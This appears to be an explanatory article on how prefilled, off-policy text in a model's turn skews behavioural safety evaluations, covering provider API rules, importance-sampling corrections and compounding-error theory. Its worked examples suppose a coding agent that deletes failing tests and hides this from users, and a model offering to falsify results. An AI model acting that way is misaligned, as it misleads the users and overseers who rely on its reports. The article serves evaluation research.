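# How off-policy prefilled responses distort behavioral evaluations of language models

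## What a prefill is and why evaluators use it

A prefill is text that someone else puts in a language model's turn of a conversation, which the model then continues or answers from. Software developers use prefills mostly to control the format of answers. People who test models for dishonest or dangerous conduct insert a few sentences, or a few hundred messages, to put a model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself, and then watch what it does next. But the inserted text may be something the model would almost never have written. The test can then measure how the model reacts to odd text attributed to it, when the tester wanted to know how it behaves when it writes its own responses.

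### How a chat model takes in a conversation

A chat model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user sees separate messages, but before the model runs, software joins them into one string and adds marker tokens that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The string typically starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the user's message and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that closes the turn.

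The procedure does not record who wrote each token. The model receives its own earlier words as input in the same way as the user's words, with only the markers to separate them. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding hidden behaviors in models, includes a tool that ends the sequence with the marker for a user's turn, so that the model writes a message as if it were the user. Similarly, to prefill a response, the evaluator opens the model's turn, writes some text, and leaves the turn unclosed, so the model continues from that text. In an example from LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the manual page of a library that connects programs to many different models, the programmer starts the answer with "Argentina" and a DeepSeek model returns "won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." A model may still be able to tell from style or content that the words are not its own, which researchers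 call prefill awareness.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to choose between indie games and blockbuster games. On its own, the model picks indie games. The researchers then wrote the start of its answer themselves, inserting a passage that praised blockbusters. The *prefix* is everything before the point where the model starts to generate: any system prompt, the question, and the inserted praise. The *continuation* is what the model writes from there. In this continuation, Claude ended up saying that it would lean toward indie games after all.

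The model's unprompted "Indie games" is *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from the model's own output distribution in that context. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the rule is the set of probabilities it gives to next tokens. The praise of blockbusters is *off-policy* because it did not come from that distribution. Text can be off-policy even if the tested model wrote it. Suppose Claude was instructed to argue for blockbusters, and an evaluator pasted the result into a conversation that lacks the instruction. Claude might never have written those words in the new context. Off-policy text also varies in how unlikely the model was to write it. A person might happen to write the exact sentence the model was going to write, in which case inserting it would change nothing, or might write one that the model would produce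 once in a billion attempts.

### Four places to insert text

The simplest prefill supplies the opening words of an answer. Wang and colleagues used about 25 words, cut off mid-sentence. In ordinary software, programmers use prefills to control the format of the answer. Groq, which hosts open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), shows programmers how to start the answer with the characters that open a Python code block, so that the model writes the code without an introduction. Evaluators want the same control over format when a program has to score thousands of answers.

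A prefill guarantees only the words it contains. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of whether models stop reasoning when told to, prefilled answers with "The answer is" and looked at what followed. Of 5,687 outputs from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, 66% contained only the answer. In the rest the model kept writing, and in 70 of those it went on to give a different answer. Results can be much worse when the required format is unusual. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), models had to complete a program whose opening was prefilled. Three open-weight models solved one task in 192 combined attempts, and 31% to 53% of runs ended in a fatal error, depending on the model and task set. A common cause was that the models wrote the markers for their private reasoning into the middle of the program. The same models did substantially better when they submitted the program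 through a tool call, so most of the failure came from how they were asked for it. Prefills can also cause scoring errors. The prefill tool in AuditBench returns the inserted text and the model's text joined together, and a grader who does not know where the inserted text ends will score the evaluator's words as the model's.

Evaluators can also write the beginning of the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. They break off in mid-sentence and let the model finish the reasoning and answer. This lets them test whether a step in the reasoning affects the answer, which a reader can't tell from the reasoning alone. If an evaluator changes the step, keeps everything before it the same and gets a different answer, that is at least some evidence that the step mattered. Outsiders often can't access the place where a closed model's real reasoning goes, so Wang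 and colleagues used a block marked as thinking inside the visible answer. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to a model's native hidden reasoning.

A third method is to invent a complete earlier turn. In the games example, the researchers wrote a whole reply in favor of blockbusters and followed it with a fixed user message that asked for one final answer. Because the model starts a new turn, it has no half-finished sentence to complete and can more easily depart from the earlier reply. Invented or borrowed turns also let an evaluator give every model the same history. Otherwise, differences between models partly reflect the different conversations they had. Wang and colleagues had this problem with Petri, an automated testing tool in which an auditing model adapts its messages to the tested model's replies. For another experiment, they therefore showed 14 models the same existing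 conversations. However, a shared history can be on-policy for at most one of the models.

The largest insertion is a whole replayed transcript of an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. The evaluator takes a record of messages, commands and results, often from another model's session, and has the tested model take over partway. This takes much less computing than waiting for rare states to arise. If an agent begins to sabotage its task in one session out of 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing this once, and about a million to collect a hundred cases. Each session might take an hour or more of computing. A replayed transcript puts the agent at the critical moment on every run. Continuation tests, which start a model partway through a record of bad conduct, rely on this, and Wang and colleagues note that on-policy examples of seriously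 bad conduct are hard to obtain.

Researchers also insert text into a model's turn to test whether its safeguards hold, and as an experimental control when they study its persona or its ability to report on its own internal states. Off-policy text can appear outside tests too. In AI control, a family of safety measures designed to work even if a model acts against its operators, the operators may edit or replace a suspect model's output during deployment.

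### Three questions behind one number

A prefilled test usually produces a percentage, which is easy to mistake for a measure of something the test did not measure. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in one session out of 1,000 so that its program seems to work, and hides the deletion from the user in 40% of those sessions. The agent then deceives users in this way in four sessions out of 10,000, which is *how often the behavior occurs in use*.

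An evaluator who inserts the deletion and has the agent write its report is instead testing what the agent does *once it is in that state*. At best, this test can estimate the 40%. It can't reveal the one in a thousand, however many times it is run, because the evaluator made the deletion happen every time. To get from 40% to a rate in actual use, someone has to measure separately how often the agent gets into that state on its own.

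Even the 40% depends on what "that state" means, because many different transcripts fit the description "the agent has deleted a test." In the agent's own sessions, a deletion might come after an hour of failed repairs and some reasoning about the deadline. In a transcript borrowed from another model, it might come abruptly, in a different style and with no reasoning. If the agent is more candid after one kind of lead-up than the other, an evaluation that uses the borrowed transcript gives the wrong figure for the agent's own sessions.

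Evaluators also use prefills to test *how the model behaves in the worst case*, meaning whether any prefix at all leads it to do the harmful thing. A prefix that the model would never have written is still relevant to this test if somebody else could put it there. A paying customer with API access may be able to, while a person typing into a chat window normally controls only the user's turns. A bad result can matter a lot for a model that strangers are able to prefill, even though it provides almost no evidence about how often ordinary users will encounter the behavior. If the model behaves well, the result covers only the prefixes that the evaluator tried.

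### Which providers accept prefills at the end of 2026

Outside evaluators can prefill a closed model's response only if the company's programming interface (API) allows it, and the newest closed models no longer allow a prefill in the final turn. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the Claude 3.5 period, called prefilling a "powerful technique" and recommended it for controlling the output format and keeping a model in character. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, says that Claude Mythos Preview and models from Claude 4.6 onward reject any request that ends in a partial model turn. The stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. Older models still accept prefills, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the company's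 latest models do not.

Google introduced the same restriction in the summer of 2026, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and covering all future Gemini releases. Requests to these models return an error if the last non-empty turn belongs to the model. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove prefilled turns.

OpenAI's position is less explicit. Its API accepts messages labeled "assistant", the usual name for the model's side, so evaluators can supply complete earlier turns. *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, describes these messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions." The plainest statement about continuing an unfinished turn is a reply on the company's developer forum, apparently from another user, to the question *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant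 message*. According to the reply, the API always opens a new message, in which the model may continue the text or repeat it. *Thinking Inertia* left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash because its researchers could not verify that either would continue a partial answer.

Prefilling is easiest with open-weight models, because an evaluator who runs one on their own hardware writes the token sequence directly and can put anything in it. Some hosting companies, including Groq and Fireworks, also pass prefills through to the model, and DeepSeek offers an interface for them. In a paper published before Google's restriction, Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. An evaluator has to check that the model continues the inserted text, because an interface can accept a prefill without returning an error and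 then have the model start a new response. The experiment then tests how the model responds after an invented earlier turn.

Evaluators can still use invented turns and replayed transcripts when a provider refuses prefills. Anthropic's rule applies only to the last turn, and Google's error also depends on whose turn comes last. An evaluator can include any model messages earlier in the history as long as it ends with a user's message or a tool's result.

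The reasoning is harder to supply. Recent Claude models return their reasoning in blocks that the developer sends back with the next request, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block is valid only after the exact system prompt, tools and messages that preceded it. If an evaluator edits an earlier turn and sends back the reasoning that followed it, the API either rejects the request or drops the reasoning. Evaluators can insert turns from another company's model only as text and tool calls. A recent Claude model can normally see its earlier reasoning in its own sessions, so a replayed history without that reasoning differs from a real one even if the wording matches. Claude Fable 5.2 also has its thinking mode permanently on, and at high effort it reasons before almost every reply, so an evaluator cannot turn the reasoning off to test how the model would react to an inserted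 turn without it.

For interrupted answers, Anthropic suggests quoting the partial text in a user message and asking the model to continue. That works for software, but it changes an evaluator's experiment, because the model now receives the text as the user's account of what it wrote. Some evaluators drop the tests that no longer run. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed eight test instructions that depended on prefill, leaving 149, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in the study that accepted partial prefills. One of the eight had an auditing model begin the tested model's thoughts with an unfinished sentence about its long-term goals. The study therefore didn't run that test on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their developers still could, because they hold the weights and can write any prefix.

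## What a prefilled test estimates

Suppose a model answers the same user message many times. Every answer starts with some opening, say its first 30 tokens, and then continues. Let $h$ be the prefix that ends with this opening, $p(h)$ the probability that the model writes the opening, and $b(h)$ the probability that it misbehaves afterwards. Each answer has exactly one opening, so the overall rate of misbehavior is a sum over all the openings the model could write:

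$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,b(h)$$

An evaluator can cut a response at any point because a model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) writes out this factorization. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls $b(h)$ the "prefix value function."

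In a prefilled test, the evaluator chooses the openings. If the evaluator uses each opening with frequency $q(h)$, the test gives

$$T = \sum_h q(h)\,b(h)$$

The model still writes the continuation, so $b(h)$ stays in the formula, but $q(h)$ replaces $p(h)$. With one fixed prefill, the result is $b(h)$ for that prefill.

Prefilling can greatly inflate the measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model writes a bad opening, such as an offer to falsify a result, in one of every 1,000 responses, and misbehaves in 60% of the responses that begin this way. After any other opening, it misbehaves once in 10,000 responses. Its overall rate of misbehavior in use is $0.001 \times 0.6 + 0.999 \times 0.0001$, or about 0.07%. An evaluator who inserts the bad opening on every run measures a rate of 60%, more than 850 times as high.

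The prefilled result can also fail to reflect an improvement. If the developer retrains the model so that it writes the bad opening only once in 10,000 responses, the rate in use drops to about 0.016%, but the test still gives 60%. The test can even rank two models in the wrong order. A model that writes the bad opening once in 100 responses and then misbehaves 20% of the time would score a third of what the original model does on the test, but its rate in use would be about 0.21%, three times the original's.

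Prefills can also make a model look too safe. Suppose an evaluator inserts an ordinary opening, perhaps to control the format. The test then gives a misbehavior rate of 0.01%, a seventh of the true rate, because most of this model's misbehavior starts with the opening that the prefill rules out.

### Weighting the result

An evaluator who knows how often the model writes the bad opening can easily fix part of the problem. Multiplying 60% by one in 1,000 gives 0.06%, the bad opening's contribution to the total. The other 0.01% comes from openings the evaluator never tried.

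The general method is called importance sampling. The evaluator multiplies each result by a weight, $p(h)/q(h)$, the probability of the opening in use divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose half of the runs start with the bad opening and half start with ordinary openings drawn from the model. Results after the bad opening get a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and the rest get $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. The weighted average is 0.07% again. This can save a lot of computing, because about 200 runs with the bad opening are enough to estimate the 60% misbehavior rate to within seven percentage points, whereas 10,000 ordinary responses would contain only about seven cases of misbehavior.

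*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind to estimate how often five open-weight models comply with each of 313 harmful requests. The researchers made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the activation pattern associated with refusal. The unsafe version writes the first tokens and the original model writes the rest, with the switching point tuned among other settings. This is effectively a prefilled test with weights. Because the original model writes the later tokens both in the test and in use, their probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on the opening. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall.

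The method worked because the unsafe version remained similar to the original. When the researchers changed the activations more strongly, harmful answers became more common, but the two models' probabilities moved further apart and the estimates became noisier. The method also requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues leave a version that needs only prefilling and token probabilities to future work.

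Even a model's own sentences are very improbable as exact strings. If a model gives each of 30 tokens a probability of one half, the whole opening has a probability of about one in a billion. This doesn't matter when the evaluator draws openings from the model, because $p$ and $q$ are then the same and every weight is 1. Text from a person or an unrelated model is often much less probable. If the tested model gives the tokens of such a 30-token opening a typical probability of one in 20, the whole opening has a probability of about $10^{-39}$, and multiplying a 60% result by that number gives practically zero. This is the correct contribution of that exact wording, but it leaves out all the other bad openings the model might write.

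More runs help only if the two sources of text are fairly similar. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate takes about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p(h)/q(h))$ over openings drawn from the model. The divergence adds up over tokens. At a total of 5, the evaluator needs about 150 samples, but an average of 1 per token over 30 tokens requires about ten trillion. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates this threshold for rare events, where $q$ is compared with the outcomes in which the event happens. The inserted openings in a prefilled test should therefore resemble those that precede the model's own misbehavior, and these openings may look quite different from its typical ones.

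Weights also can't correct for openings that are missing from the test. Dorman and colleagues state that the substitute distribution must cover everything the model could write. For a single rate, it is enough to cover the openings after which the behavior can occur. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small story-writing model. They tuned two weighted methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, to find stories above a high toxicity threshold. Both methods came within 8% of a reference rate from about a million ordinary samples. The researchers then lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the same samples. Both methods now gave less than half of the reference rate, because they had concentrated on the more toxic stories.

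Instead of calculating the probabilities of exact strings, an evaluator may count how often the model writes any opening of the relevant kind and multiply that frequency by the prefilled result. Sampling 10,000 openings takes much less compute than running 10,000 full sessions. But this method assumes that the inserted openings are typical of the model's own bad openings. Suppose the 60% in the example is an average over two kinds of bad opening. Three quarters include some explanation, and misbehavior follows 50% of them. The rest are abrupt, and misbehavior follows 90% of them. An evaluator who inserts only abrupt openings gets 90%, and so estimates a contribution of 0.09% instead of the true 0.06%.

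### How large the gap can be

Total variation distance measures how much the evaluator's openings differ from the model's own:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |p(h)-q(h)|$$

It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one set of openings. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no openings in common. It limits the gap between the rate in use and the result of the test:

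$$|R-T| \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Some openings are more common in the test than in use, and others are less common. The total surplus in the first group equals the total variation distance, as does the total shortfall in the second. The gap therefore cannot exceed this distance, and it equals the distance if the model always misbehaves after the overrepresented openings and never after the underrepresented ones.

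In the worked example, the distance is $1 - 0.001 = 0.999$, so the bound allows a gap of 99.9 percentage points. The actual gap is about 59.9. An evaluator who knew how much $b(h)$ varies could use a tighter bound:

$$|R-T| \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\,(b_{\max}-b_{\min})$$

Here that comes to $0.999 \times (0.6 - 0.0001)$, which is exactly the gap. If the behavior is equally likely after every opening, $b_{\max}$ and $b_{\min}$ are equal, so no prefill can change the result.

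The simple bound is of little use for rare behavior. Even if 99% of the openings in a test came from the model and 1% from elsewhere, the measured rate of a behavior could be 1.07% when its true rate is 0.07%. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, since two sets of openings that share no exact wording have a distance of 1 even if the model responds to both in the same way. The distance never shrinks as the inserted text gets longer, which matters for the theory of compounding error.

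Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, derives a related bound for audits that score a fixed set of answers from a dataset. If the penalty for an answer lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$, the average penalty in the audit differs from the average in use by at most $2L_{\max}\mathrm{TV}$. For a yes-or-no behavior, $L_{\max}$ is 1, so the bound is twice the total variation distance. The argument above shows that the factor of 2 is unnecessary in this case.

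In Razeghi's case, the tested model writes none of the text that the audit scores, whereas in a prefilled test it writes the continuation, so any difference comes from the opening. Razeghi also observes that fixed answers cannot show whether the model would have asked a clarifying question or refused. A prefill can hide the same choice if the model would normally have made it in its opening words.

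### If the tokens are the same

None of this makes the 60% wrong for the opening that the evaluator inserted. Nearly all chat models are transformers, which compute their internal activations at each position from the tokens up to that position. Software usually stores some of these results during generation to avoid repeating the work, but recomputing them from the same tokens gives the same values. The LessWrong post *notes on transformer consciousness* makes this point in an argument about whether models have experiences. If someone feeds a model's own text back to it as a prefill, the activations are the same as when the model generated it, so nothing in the network differs between the two cases.

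Given the same tokens in the same context, a model assigns the same probabilities to the next token whether it wrote the earlier tokens or an evaluator inserted them. This is the best argument for prefilling, because an evaluator can save one of the model's own responses, cut it at any point and generate again from there without introducing off-policy text. It also means that prefill awareness can't come from a memory of having written the text.

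But the identical-tokens argument covers only the exact prefix that the evaluator used, and evaluators usually want that prefix to represent others. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewrite that had the highest estimate of the 25. These rewrites changed the user's message, but the identical-tokens argument doesn't rule out equally large effects from wording in the model's own turn. Models also process improbable text differently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat-trained models are much less certain about the next token when the preceding text is not their own.

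Hidden reasoning can also make two contexts different even when their visible text is the same. For example, the coding agent that deletes a failing test hides this from the user 40% of the time. In half of these sessions, it might reason that the test is obsolete and then hide the deletion 5% of the time. In the other half, it might reason about how to look successful and then hide the deletion 75% of the time. If an evaluator replays the visible actions without any reasoning, the agent is in neither situation, and the measured rate may not be 40%. The replay omits nothing, however, if the agent's software normally removes earlier reasoning before the next step.

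The same visible text can also come from different tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates "having" as "h" and "aving." When software converts the saved text back into tokens, it may split the word into "hav" and "ing." The chat template, the set of rules for adding turn markers, can also change the sequence when a reply becomes part of the history. According to research cited in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), models mostly handle unusual splits well. But an unusual split of an unsafe request can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Evaluators can keep the tokens the same by saving the original token IDs and reusing them, as the training system in *ProRL Agent* (2026) does. Even then, different software running the same model can give slightly different probabilities because of numerical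 precision.

Evaluation software sometimes adds unintended text. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, an evaluation framework, had inserted hidden tags into saved messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. The tags were visible only in the raw API requests, so an evaluator who compared only the displayed transcripts would have missed them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models attributed the messages to themselves.

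### Which questions the result can answer

A prefilled test is best suited to finding out what a model does once it is in a particular state. If the state is a single prefix, the test estimates $b(h)$ directly, provided that the tokens, any hidden reasoning and the sampling settings match those in use. If the state covers a whole set of prefixes $S$, such as every one in which the agent has deleted a test, the rate of misbehavior in it is

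$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{h \in S} p(h)\,b(h)}{\sum_{h \in S} p(h)}$$

A prefilled test gives this rate if the evaluator's prefixes occur in the same proportions as the model's own, or if the evaluator corrects the proportions with weights. It also gives roughly this rate if $b(h)$ is about the same throughout the state. The evaluator can partly check this last condition by trying several versions of the lead-up, though versions by the same outside author may all differ from the model's own text in the same way.

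To estimate the rate in use, the evaluator still has to measure how often the model enters the state and how often it misbehaves outside it, for instance by rejection sampling or staged estimates. The evaluator also needs a realistic mix of user requests, since the sums above are for a single message. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about automated searches for harmful prompts, which can show where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Their method estimates probabilities under an artificial distribution of prompts. They found that the estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions, and they warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

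The worst case is the largest $b(h)$ among all the prefixes that somebody could give the model, regardless of $p(h)$. If any prefix produces misbehavior 60% of the time, the maximum is at least 60%. By contrast, 300 runs from one prefix without any misbehavior show only that the rate after that prefix is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

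## Exposure bias and the theory of compounding error

Long before anyone prefilled a chat model, researchers worried that training left language models unprepared to continue unfamiliar text. A model normally learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text. An early mistake can put it in a context unlike any in its training data, where it may make further mistakes. Theoretical work gives bounds on how bad this problem can get, and part of that work applies to prefilled tests.

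### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a passage from the real tokens before it, a method called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the passage is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gives most of its probability to "ran" after "The cat." Training adjusts the parameters to make "sat" more likely, and the model predicts the next word from "The cat sat." It never has to continue from "The cat ran." When the finished model generates text, nobody corrects its mistakes, so it has to continue from whatever it wrote.

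In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that a model's early mistakes could quickly grow because the model might be in a state it had never seen in training. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem *exposure bias*, because the model has been exposed only to the training data and not to its own predictions.

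Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy, which mixes the two kinds of context. For each token in training, the model receives either the true previous token or one that it generated, chosen at random. At first it nearly always receives the true token, and the share of generated tokens rises as training goes on. In a test on image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only generated tokens from the start reduced the score to 11.2, because an untrained model produces nearly random words. Replacing true tokens with random words from the vocabulary gave 29.2, so some of the benefit came from practice with any kind of flawed context.

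Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling can teach the wrong continuation. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk," the training target is still the fifth word of the reference, so the model is trained to write "walk" a second time. Their method, MIXER, starts with a model trained in the ordinary way and gradually lets it write more of each sequence itself. It then rewards the complete output using the same score used for testing. The model learns from contexts it produced, without being pushed into bad sentences to match a reference word by word.

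### How mistakes can compound

Robotics researchers had already analyzed the same problem in machines that learn from demonstrations. In the simplest method, *behavior cloning*, they record what an expert did in each situation and train a learner to predict the action from the situation. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, so the learner learns to predict each action from the previous one. This works well on recordings of human drivers, but when the car drives itself and brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

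Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage from compounding errors. In a simple version of their argument, a learner imitates an expert on a task with $T$ steps, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The learner makes a mistake whenever it takes a different action. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's probability of a mistake at step $t$ in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all $T$ steps. The learner's *regret* is the expected number of mistakes it makes when acting by itself, minus the expert's number, which is zero.

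If the learner is as accurate in its own states as in the expert's, the error rates simply add up to $T\varepsilon$.

For the upper limit, consider the learner's first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert could have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. Counting step $t$ itself, $T-t+1$ steps remain, and at worst the learner gets all of them wrong. This gives

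$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With 50 steps and an average error rate of 1%, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.5 mistakes and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 25. Doubling the number of steps doubles $T\varepsilon$ and quadruples $T^2\varepsilon$.

The average reaches the full 25 mistakes only if all of the learner's errors in the expert's states fall on the first step, so that it goes wrong immediately in half of its runs, and it never chooses correctly again after going wrong. If the probability of a first mistake is instead 1% at every step, and the learner still never recovers, it makes about 10.9 mistakes on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts each output from the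 previous one. The paper's formula for this example gives about 9.4 mistakes with the same numbers. It fits a chain of yes-or-no answers in which one slip reverses every later answer until another slip reverses them back. Both totals are around 20 times $T\varepsilon$, so compounding can be severe well below the upper limit.

A learner can make fewer mistakes than the lower figure, $T\varepsilon$, if it tends to reach states that are easier for it than those the expert reaches.

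Spencer and colleagues describe when the worst case is a real danger. If the learner's model is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly, sufficient data can bring $\varepsilon$ down to zero, so no errors compound. The quadratic limit becomes unavoidable when the model cannot reproduce the expert and its mistakes lead to states that the demonstrations never include. But demonstrations often include at least a few examples of getting into trouble and recovering. If no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert, the learner's error rate in its own states is at most $C\varepsilon$, and its total is at most $CT\varepsilon$. With $C = 5$, the total in the example is at most 2.5 mistakes. Spencer and colleagues speculate that this intermediate case is fairly common in practice.

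### Training in the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. They first train a learner on the expert's demonstrations. They then let the learner act, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. They add these labels to the earlier data, train a new learner on everything, and repeat. If one learner lets a car drift to the edge of the road, the next trains on examples of how to steer back. The method outperformed earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

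The error rate $\varepsilon$ is now measured on the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues show that regret is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, they compare handing control to the expert after one step, after two, and so on. Each extra step adds cost only if the learner errs at that step, and then at most $u$, so the expected total over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If mistakes are the only cost, $u$ is at most 1, and the example again gives 0.5 mistakes. If a single action, such as driving off a bridge, can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic limit returns.

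DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any state, which is hard to arrange for text. Ranzato and colleagues point out that computing the best next word after an arbitrary string of words is generally infeasible. Scheduled sampling avoids this difficulty by keeping the original sentence as the target, which leads to "I took a walk walk."

### The dispute over language models

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the imitation bounds to language models. It treats the context as the state, the next token as the action, and the source of the training text as the expert. Adding the token to the context produces the new state. Under this mapping, and with the usual loss function, teacher forcing is the same as behavior cloning.

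Their experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They had it continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, to a length of at most 512 tokens. To measure its errors, they needed to know what the expert would have written after GPT-2's own text, so they used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, in place of the expert. They call this second model the oracle. The error at each token was the average log ratio between the oracle's probability for the next token and GPT-2's, which is zero when the two models agree.

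Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, as the theory predicts for compounding, but stayed far below the theoretical maximum. When GPT-2 always chose its most probable token, its total error was 61% above the level expected without any accumulation. With ordinary random sampling, the excess was 39%. A 61% excess is about 1.6 times $T\varepsilon$, whereas the bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ would be several hundred times as high at these lengths. The bound also applies only loosely to this experiment, because it assumes a loss of at most 1 per step, and the experiment measures error as a log ratio, which has no maximum.

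Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts existing text, was a poor guide to how errors accumulate. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-step error on human text, but only 0.40 with regret per token on GPT-2's own text.

The main weakness of the experiment is the oracle, which was itself a small model trained by teacher forcing. GPT-2 often fell into repeating the same sentence, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles would have given the oracle little exposure to such text. The oracle's probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to what a person would write next after a repetitive passage, and some of the growing disagreement could have come from its errors. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, as an early attempt to measure compounding error in a language model.

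Earlier work had found almost no compounding. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after real text than after its own. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it prefixes of both kinds, and compared the 20 words it wrote next. Real prefixes improved the automatic scores by about 1% or less, and the advantage did not grow with longer prefixes. Human raters scored the continuations' quality from 0 to 5, with averages of 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's text.

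He and colleagues then damaged real prefixes by shuffling their words. This lowered one quality score by 6% to 10%, so the model was sensitive to bad contexts. But much of the loss disappeared when they let the model keep writing for a while before scoring its text. They call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it prevents errors from building up during normal generation.

They also ran an experiment that avoids the problem with Arora and colleagues' oracle. They treated a large model's samples as "real" text and trained a smaller model on them. Since the large model's probabilities were correct by definition, they could measure the smaller model's errors exactly, even after strange text. Its errors were at most about 3% larger after its own prefixes than after real ones, again with no increase for longer prefixes.

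This is better evidence than a comparison with an approximate oracle, but it covers shorter texts. He and colleagues mostly used prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens and checked a few of 80 or 100, while Arora and colleagues followed GPT-2 for several hundred. An effect that builds up slowly could be too small to notice in the shorter experiments. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures do not capture overall quality. A model that ignores its context and picks words at random according to their frequency would pass their test, because a bad prefix cannot make it worse. Together, the two papers suggest that compounding in these early models was at most mild, and far from the theoretical limit.

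### When the quadratic term disappears

Later theory helps explain why compounding can be so mild. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes complete runs instead of single steps. The probability $\rho$ that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A run without a disagreement has no extra loss, and any other run has an extra loss of at most $T$, so regret is at most $T\rho$. If the learner disagrees somewhere in 1% of 50-step runs, it makes at most 0.5 mistakes per run on average.

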